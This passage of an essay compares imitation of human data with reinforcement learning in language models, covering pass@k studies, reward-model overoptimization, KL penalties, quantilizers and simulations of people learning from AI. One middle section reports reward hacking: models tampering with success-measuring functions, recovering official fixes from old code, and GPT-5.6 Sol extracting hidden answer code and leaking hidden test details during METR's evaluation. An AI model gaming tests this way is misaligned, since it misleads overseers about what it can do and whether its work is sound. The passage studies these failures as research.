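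The reward for consistent language slightly reduced the model's performance, but the developers accepted this because it made the output readable. A clear score for correct answers was enough to improve reasoning but did not keep the writing readable, and human examples were a convenient way to teach that. However, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what the demonstrations contributed to reasoning itself.

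### New abilities, or better odds?

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it now usually solves problems it used to solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving each model many attempts at every problem.

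Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as given earlier, and the model's score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, the score approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all.

In a hypothetical test, the original model solves each problem in the first half on 10% of attempts and each problem in the second half on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves each problem in the first half on 90% of attempts and never solves any in the second half.

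| Attempts per problem (k) | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 128 | 86% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50% |

With one attempt the trained model is far better, and with more than about 16 the original overtakes it.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their comparisons. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the originals overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

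Training increased both the number of problems the models solved on nearly every attempt and the number they never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models gave high probability to the trained models' answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they already had and does not add new ones. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning helped most on questions the model already solved fairly often.

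The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below what the original model achieved in 256 attempts. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. This is odd, because the penalty discourages the model from moving away from the original, yet the model lost more of what the original could do. In AlphaStar, the penalty had the opposite effect and helped preserve variety.

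A 7-billion-weight model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems at every k than it had before this training, which reinforcement learning had not achieved. This supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion about small models, since copying a stronger teacher expanded what the student could do. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with a great deal of it.

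#### What many attempts leave out

A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 12% of the problems right at least once in 128 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the original model had sound reasoning for five of six questions, and the trained model for four. Programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck, gave the same pattern, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, although the hand-checked samples were small.

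A correct answer among 128 is also of little use to someone who can't recognise it. A program can pick out the right attempt at code or a formal proof, but a person who asks for medical advice and gets one right answer and 127 wrong ones is no better off. Yue and colleagues said explicitly that they meant to measure the limits of a model's ability, not its practical value.

A harder problem is defining "already present". A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense training can never add an answer. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could already have played any winning game by extraordinary luck, but it still learned to play Go through training. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, but replied that their original models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, a practical number for researchers.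 The dispute is therefore about degree, since raising a success rate from one in a billion to 90% in practice creates a new ability, whereas raising it from 5% to 90% improves reliability.

Long tasks make it even harder to tell whether reinforcement learning has taught a model something new or made it more reliable at what it could already do. If a task takes ten steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a model from almost never finishing a task to finishing it more often than not, just by making each step more reliable.

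Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and suggested that longer runs or tasks with many turns might. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, which their comparison did not include. The 2025 paper *ProRL* has since argued the opposite, that prolonged training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for training on a curriculum, in which problems are chosen or ordered to suit the model's current ability. A curriculum addresses reinforcement learning's weakness on hard problems, because a model that has mastered somewhat easier ones may start to succeed occasionally on problems it used to fail every time.

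#### Varying the prior on purpose

Outsiders don't know exactly what is in a commercial model's pretraining data, so the model may have already learned an ability that seems new after reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this problem by controlling all the training data and varying each stage separately. Mid-training comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the K2 Team's extra training on selected text is an example.

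The researchers examined whether a model can apply its reasoning in settings that were rare in its pretraining data. It could, but only if pretraining had included at least a small amount of data from those settings. With the total training budget fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems of a kind the model had not trained on.

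A weak prior can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but more imitation before the trials was worth the time. This result agrees with the earlier calculations, in which the first few successes matter far more than the rest. It is uncertain how well the result carries over to models trained on trillions of tokens, because the researchers controlled the experiment by using data they could fully specify.

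### Problems that no human had solved

A model can't copy a solution to a problem that nobody has solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, including on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Announcements of this kind tend to list successes but not failures. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its Astra model, all with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none had been peer reviewed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many, how much people had helped, or what the failed attempts cost. Without the number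 of failed attempts, readers can't calculate the model's success rate.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and counts failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a good journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

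By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions from outside the test, by people or by AI, and many of them appeared together when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October. All the models Epoch had tested were trained on data that predated the solutions.

These results rule out the simplest form of copying, in which a model repeats an answer it has seen, but they don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. A new proof may combine known techniques from papers in the pretraining data, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model to combine them, to keep working for hours, or merely to write Lean that compiles. The developers use both imitation and reinforcement learning and have not published a comparison that separates their effects.

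A company could make this comparison by running its own model on the 68 problems at several points in its training, before and after reinforcement learning. At $300 per problem, one run would cost at most $20,400. The version straight from pretraining would probably score zero, since it may be unable to work with tools for hours, and a fair test would have to help it with that. Testing versions from partway through reinforcement learning would be more informative. Only the developers have these versions, so outside researchers can't do this for the strongest models.

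Lean also recreates the conditions that made Go suitable for learning without people, so success on open mathematics problems is weaker evidence about fields such as medicine, which lack those conditions.

### The case for experience and the case for the prior

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras: simulation, which produced AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which is now starting.

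David Silver argued in the AlphaGo Zero paper that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even good data may limit the performance of a system that learns to reproduce it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same reason for skipping demonstrations. A system that learns from outcomes has no such limit, at least in principle, because the outcome doesn't depend on whether any person would have made the same choice. AlphaGo Zero is the strongest evidence for this view, and R1-Zero provides weaker support.

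A learner that never succeeds gains nothing from experience, which is why a prior from human data matters. Silver also helped lead the AlphaStar team, whose agent without human data lost to StarCraft II's easiest opponent. R1-Zero needed a pretrained model to start from, and in the Carnegie Mellon experiments reinforcement learning carried over to rare settings only when pretraining had covered them at least a little. If Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, the prior also limits what a model can eventually do, so better results require better imitation as well as more trials.

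These positions conflict less than they seem to. Silver and Sutton write that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which still allows them to start from human data, and few defenders of the prior think that imitation alone is enough. The two sides disagree about whether the prior's influence fades. If it does, a model with enough good trials ends up in the same place whatever it first copied. Otherwise, what it first copied continues to affect which solutions it can find. AlphaGo Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero hints that starting from human data can have lasting effects even after very many trials, but the two systems differed in other ways too. For language models, nobody has published a run long enough to settle the question.

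The distinction between human data and experience is also shifting. Any developer can now train on the proofs that OpenAI released in October. A later model could therefore copy, from its pretraining data, a proof that an earlier model had worked out for a problem no person had solved. Epoch AI has planned for this. When it tests a model whose training data is recent enough to include a solution, it can leave out that problem and compare all models on the rest.

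## When the reward is wrong and closeness to human behaviour helps

Copy-first learners avoid Rogers' result because they can tell whether a copied behaviour works. The earlier calculation assumed they are never wrong about this. Suppose instead that they misjudge a copy with probability e, rejecting some good copies and keeping some bad ones. As before, the environment changes in 10% of generations, and a trial lowers fitness by 0.2 and succeeds half the time.

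Let q be the share of the population with the right behaviour. A copy is good with probability g = 0.9q. Learners make a trial if they wrongly reject a good copy or rightly reject a bad one, so the share that does so is

t = g × e + (1 − g) × (1 − e)

and the share with the right behaviour is

q = g × (1 − e) + 0.5 × t

Substituting 0.9q for g simplifies this to q = 0.45q + 0.5(1 − e), so q = (1 − e)/1.1. Mean fitness is 1 + q − 0.2t.

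| How often the test errs | Share with the right behaviour | Share making a trial | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 91% | 18% | 1.87 |
| 10% | 82% | 31% | 1.76 |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 1.35 |
| Always | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

When the test has an error rate of 10%, most of the loss comes from rejecting good copies. About three-quarters of copies are good, and a learner that discards a good one has an even chance of finding the right behaviour again. If the test's only errors were passing bad copies, 89% of learners would be right, compared with 84% if its only errors were rejecting good ones.

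When the test is wrong 50% of the time, it is no better than chance. Fewer learners are right than if everyone relied on trial and error alone (45% against 50%), but mean fitness is slightly higher (1.35 against 1.30) because only half of them carry out a trial, which lowers fitness. Above an error rate of about 56%, trial and error alone gives higher mean fitness. If the test is always wrong, nobody ends up correct, because once every copied behaviour is bad, every copy passes the test and nobody tries anything else.

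Reinforcement learning with a faulty test can go wrong faster than in this example, where the errors fall at random and the test plays no part in judging trials. In reinforcement learning, the test determines which trials to reinforce, so training makes a model produce more of whatever the test wrongly rewards.

### Training too hard on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the test is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains too long against one.

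Because human judgements are expensive, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of its judgements were used to train smaller reward models. A language model with 1.2 billion weights was then trained to score well on a smaller reward model, while the large one scored the same answers. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which was treated as the truth, rose at first and then fell.

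The true score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the gain in true score is

R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at a divergence of about 7.4 nats, the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms. By about 55 nats the model is back where it started, and further training makes it worse than before.

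Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score started to fall later. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they barely beat chance. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence for a language model with 6 billion weights as for the smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

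Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true score at any given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Their experiment also leaves out the gap between the answers people mark as better and what they want, which is a second source of error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used another model's judgements as the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model should be allowed to move from its prior, given the number of human comparisons behind its reward.

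### Models that exploit tests

Programs that check a model's work also have gaps, which can let the model earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted (reward hacking).

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that measures success. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without human demonstrations. Thaman associates reinforcement learning after pretraining with substantially more reward hacking. But R1-Zero differs from the other models in many ways, so its rate alone does not show that the lack of demonstrations caused the hacking.

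Models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard programming tasks, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some recovered the official fix from old versions of the code stored alongside the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agent could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap may come from ordinary bugs rather than from exploiting the visible tests, but either way the visible score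 overstated how well the programs worked.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

Exploits also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

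METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

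| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating attempts as successes overstates a model's ability, but counting them all as failures may understate it, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

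The model was not learning during this evaluation, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But developers reward models for passing similar tasks in training. A developer who reinforced every passing attempt would have trained the model to do more of what METR counted as cheating.

### How the KL penalty limits exploits

Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's prior probability by an amount that depends only on its reward. If a genuine solution and an exploit both earn a reward of 1, training multiplies their probabilities by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior. The penalty therefore works well against exploits that are rare in the prior compared with genuine solutions.

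Suppose the prior produces an exploit once in 10,000 attempts on each of two problems. It genuinely solves the easier problem once in 1,000 attempts and the harder one once in a million. Wrong answers get no reward, and the penalty's weight is 0.1.

| | Genuine solution | Exploit | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, after training | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Harder problem, after training | 0.7% | 68% | 31% |

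On the harder problem, the KL penalty preserves a ratio that was already bad. This may partly explain why Thaman and *Coding or Cheating?* find more exploits on hard tasks, although the models they tested may not have been trained with a KL penalty.

Whether staying close to human behaviour helps also depends on how often the reward makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the prior and being no more useful than it.

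Suppose the prior gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 1/t gains at least about 1 in average reward, for any t. Its divergence from the prior is 0.036 nats when t is 100, 0.006 when t is 1,000 and about 0.00001 when t is a million. The policy can therefore get the same gain with almost no penalty by giving more weight to rarer and more extreme errors. With a light tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of close to 1 nat, however large t is.

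Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and if true value has no upper limit. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed on most checks. But they think real errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future rewards could be heavy-tailed. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, avoids the failure that heavy tails can cause. A model can still exploit such a test, but no single exploit can earn an enormous reward.

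### Sampling from the better part of human behaviour

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves on average, but it doesn't cap how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with such a cap, called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those a person might take, by score. It then picks one at random from the top few per cent, with each action's chance proportional to its probability in the base distribution.

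If the quantilizer draws from the top share q of the distribution, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer draws from the top 1%, so if people take a disastrous action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times. Expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 100, even if the disastrous action has the highest score.

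This quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could take the same disastrous action about 38% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In all three, reinforcement learning obtained a high reward but did badly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that drew from the top 1% was also much better than plain imitation of human players at the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two.

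The guarantee also requires that people's demonstrations be reasonably good on whatever the reward leaves out, and that there be a limit to how far the reward can underestimate an action. If the reward can underestimate without limit but never overestimates by more than a fixed amount, Carey shows that either pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee. If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

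Choosing q is another problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that turning up the risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also questions where a trusted distribution would come from. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increase in risk multiplies with each decision. An agent that picks from the top 10% in each of ten successive decisions could make a disastrous sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

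### Situations that people never faced

The prior is only an imitation of people, and the safeguard may fail where the imitation is uncertain. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this can happen even with a small KL budget.

The divergence between two policies depends on which one is measured against the other. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a 1% chance because its training data cannot rule the action out. An agent that matches the model, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

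In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to leave some probability for many things people would never do. It should leave more for simple patterns, because simple explanations deserve more weight. If behaviour that maximises the reward is also simple to describe, an agent can wait for something unprecedented and then switch to it. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a person always doing some simple thing from then on. Switching to that behaviour uses up ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of the budget. Continuing uses almost no more, since the imitator soon assigns the pattern a high probability.

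Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. The budget that permits the switch depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the triggering event and one further number. More training data helps only because the simplest events stop being unprecedented once they have occurred, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

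They also tested the idea with an open language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. An agent that started from another copy played the teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its total budget for a conversation of 256 tokens was 10 or 20 nats. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent learned to get such replies by saying nothing. It used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used almost none of it.

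With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can usually behave in a way that the base model would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in this way in even one in 22,000 real conversations. A judge model preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a large change in behaviour can produce only a small average divergence per token.

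The experiment supports only part of the argument. It showed that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that people would not engage in, but not that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. The theorem is about an ideal reasoner that no computer can run, although Cohen and colleagues think real systems may come to resemble it as they reason more carefully.

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. Under their assumptions, staying close to this imitator is at least as safe as staying close to the real person. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and they accept that any such constraint could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

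### Measuring the situations an agent reaches

A further weakness appears in long tasks, where small differences in each action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients, and whose reward puts too much weight on saving money. At every step it gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, the ordinary behaviour it started from, but over time the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

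They therefore propose penalising the agent for differing from the base policy in how often it reaches each situation and how often it takes each action there. The penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises much faster than KL when the agent does something the base policy rarely did. They prove a lower limit on the agent's true performance if the reward and the true goal are correlated under the base policy. The penalty can be smaller when this correlation is stronger.

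The table shows the true performance of agents trained on a faulty reward in four simulated environments. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
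| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. In traffic control, for example, the reward was average speed, and the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. Penalising differences in actions prevented the worst results, but did not really improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic tasks.

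The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Kwa and colleagues object that KL has the same weakness when applied to situations instead of actions. Using χ² partly answers this objection. In the example above of rare, extreme rewards, the χ² divergence stays near 1 however large t is. If extreme errors were common enough to make the reward's variance infinite, the χ² divergence could shrink too, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

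The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers found by measuring true performance. Developers usually can't measure that outside a simulation. *MONA* (2025) notes that the right strength is hard to judge when overseers can't detect reward hacking as it happens.

### The human errors that the prior keeps

A KL penalty discourages rare discoveries as well as rare exploits. AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move against Lee Sedol, for example, would incur the same penalty as an exploit equally rare in the prior. If the penalty were weak enough for a model to adopt a correct answer that people seldom give, an equally rare exploit with the same reward could take over just as easily. A stronger penalty would hold back the exploit, but the model would keep repeating the common human error.

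How strong the penalty should be therefore depends on whether the test or human practice is less reliable. With a program that checks proofs, a weak penalty loses little and lets the model correct people's mistakes. With a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons, a strong penalty is safer. Improving the test, where possible, avoids the trade-off. In Thaman's experiment, simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced exploits by 88% without lowering the models' task completion rate.

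Norms are hardest to test when a short trial doesn't reveal their benefit. Suppose that keeping promises to strangers costs a trader 1 a year, and that the resulting reputation brings in 30 in the twentieth year. A learner that tries the norm for five years loses 5 and drops it. A short test of such a norm gives the wrong answer almost every time, like the reversed test in the first table, and a learner that copied its elders without testing would do better. But that learner would also keep norms that cost 1 a year and never bring in anything, and for nineteen years nobody could tell the useful norms from the useless ones by their results. An AI model whose training episodes last minutes or hours cannot observe the difference for itself.

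## People and AI systems learning from one another

A developer training one model can set the balance between copying and trial and error. Once the model is in use, many people each decide whether to ask it or find something out for themselves, and the next model learns from what they write. Nobody sets the overall balance, so copying can spread until it is no better than learning alone, which is Rogers' equilibrium.

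### A simulated population that can ask an AI

Collins and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in a world with one right behaviour, which changes in 1% of time steps. An agent with the right behaviour has a 93% chance of surviving to the next step, and any other agent has an 85% chance. New agents replace those that die and nearly always inherit the survivors' learning habits. An agent that learns by trial finds the right behaviour 66% of the time, but a 5% penalty, which doesn't apply to copying, reduces that to 62.7%.

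When agents could learn only by trial and error, the share of well-adapted agents averaged about 0.58 over the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. This is the chance that a trial succeeds multiplied by the chance of surviving (0.627 × 0.93). When agents could also copy one another, the share stayed at 0.58, as Rogers' model predicts. It was still 0.58 after Collins and colleagues added an AI that anyone could copy without reducing their chance of survival. At the end of each step, the AI's chance of being right is set to the share of agents that are right.

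An AI like this is hardly a new source of information, because asking it is about as good as asking a person picked at random. Collins and colleagues also raised the penalty for copying from people or made such copying less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive. This didn't change the equilibrium either, because the net benefit of trial and error stayed the same.

### What helped and what did not

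Collins and colleagues then simulated changes that users, developers or regulators could make. In one, the AI was unavailable whenever its answer was less likely to be right than an agent's own trial. Agents relied on the AI much less, but the population did no better. The rule compares average success rates before anyone has seen an answer, and selection already moves agents towards whichever source works better on average.

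Checking the answer did help. Here the agents are critical social learners, which ask the AI first and make a trial of their own if its answer is wrong. An agent's chance of ending up right is

1 − (1 − chance that the copy is right) × (1 − 0.627)

The formula gives a well-adapted share of about 0.89 when the world changes in 1% of steps, 0.85 at 10% and 0.71 at 50%. Collins and colleagues also found that checking helps less when the world changes very fast.

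In the simulation, checking takes no effort and is never wrong. When everyone checks, about 12% of answers are wrong, so a check raises a user's chance of being right by only about 8 percentage points (0.12 × 0.627). Users will skip checking if the effort outweighs that gain, as in the earlier example of costly tests.

#### How often the AI updates

Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI updates to match the population's average, in a population that checks the AI's answers. Beyond a certain frequency, updating more often made almost no difference, so a developer could save money by updating less often. Updating too rarely lowered the share of the population that was well adapted, especially in a fast-changing world.

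*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one noisy observation of a fixed quantity and then repeatedly average the beliefs of the people they listen to. An AI trains on a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs, and people give some weight to its output. If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights reliably improve people's beliefs across the range of communities the model covers, but no choice does if it updates too quickly.

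The results differ because new information keeps arriving only in the simulation by Collins and colleagues, where the world changes and people keep making trials. An update there can teach the AI something new. In the second model, nobody observes anything after the start, so a fast update mostly trains the AI on beliefs it has already influenced. How often a developer should retrain therefore depends on how many new observations the data contain. In that second model, specialised AIs trained on people who know about a particular topic improved beliefs in every case, and replacing them with one general AI made beliefs worse on at least one topic.

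#### An AI that makes its own trials

An AI can also learn without people, for example by running code. When the simulated AI's own trials used few resources and usually succeeded, the population did much better, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. The supply of new knowledge no longer depended on how many people tried things for themselves.

If the AI's trials used few resources but often failed, it made many of them and spread the wrong conclusions. The population then did worse unless people checked its conclusions. By Rogers' argument, people should abandon a bad AI and return to 0.58. They may do so slowly in this simulation, because an agent with the wrong behaviour is nearly as likely to survive as one with the right behaviour.

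#### When asking weakens one's own learning

In the last set of simulations, each use of the AI multiplied an agent's own chance of a successful trial by 0.9, so ten uses would lower it from 63% to 22%. Agents still checked the AI's answers but were less able to correct the errors they found, so the population did worse than in simulations where using the AI did not reduce that chance.

The population recovered if agents could also copy people, even though copying people carried a larger penalty. Over time, agents came to prefer the source that did not reduce their own ability. A population that began in the poor state also recovered once it phased out the AI. The factor of 0.9 is an assumption, not based on any experiment on people.

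### Directing each learner to the right source

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* extends the same simulation with agents that differ in how often their trials succeed and that can ask three AIs. One AI averages the agents that copied in the previous step, another averages those that made trials, and the third averages everyone. When agents picked among these sources at random, the share of well-adapted agents was 0.578.

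The researchers then added an orchestrator, a program that estimates how well each source performs and directs every agent to a source. Although an agent could copy only its ten nearest neighbours and one of the AIs was always unavailable, the share still rose to 0.926. If the survival rates are the same as in the original simulation, the highest possible share is 0.93.

The rule that withheld a poor AI brought no gain because it judged sources by their averages, whereas the orchestrator can pick out individuals. If 58% of agents are right, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours is right is above 99.9%, so when copying fails, it is nearly always because the learner picked the wrong neighbour. In real life it is often hard to know which neighbour is right, but the simulation gives the orchestrator most of that knowledge.

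The same paper tested orchestration on 80 people answering multiple-choice mathematics questions. They could answer a question themselves or spend points to have an AI or a simulated person of average ability answer it, and they could not overrule that answer.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help available (a separate group of 20) | 60% |
| Free choice of when to hand over a question | 58% |
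| The orchestrator suggests whom to use | 61% |
| The same, but users must hand over the next question of that kind after a mistake | 65.2% |

Offering help without guidance did not raise accuracy. Accuracy in the last row is also higher than good matching alone would explain. The average person got 80% of elementary, 55% of high school and 44% of college questions right, while the AI got 62%, 44% and 51%. Choosing the better of the two at each level would average 62%. Differences between individuals could account for the rest. The researchers suggest that users became more alert, perhaps to avoid losing control of the next question.

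### How real models differ from the simulated AI

The simulated AI copies the population's average, whereas a real language model learns from people who had something to write. Suppose one person in a hundred knows how to repair a certain kind of pump and has written a manual, while the others have never written about pumps. The simulated AI would be right 1% of the time, but a language model trained on the manual could be right nearly every time. The simulation therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of language models, making specialists' knowledge available to everyone.

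Real models also make errors that an average doesn't. Collins and colleagues point out that these models learn from whatever data are most available, which represent some groups far better than others. The simulation also assumes that one behaviour is right for everybody and that the AI doesn't affect how fast the world changes.

The success rates, costs and habits in these simulations are also assumed. Collins and colleagues urge readers to use the simulations to develop intuition, not as a guide to follow mechanically. The simulations show that easy access to a population's average answer does not necessarily help that population. Data are needed to determine whether today's models resemble that average closely enough for Rogers' result to apply.

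### Training on the output of earlier models

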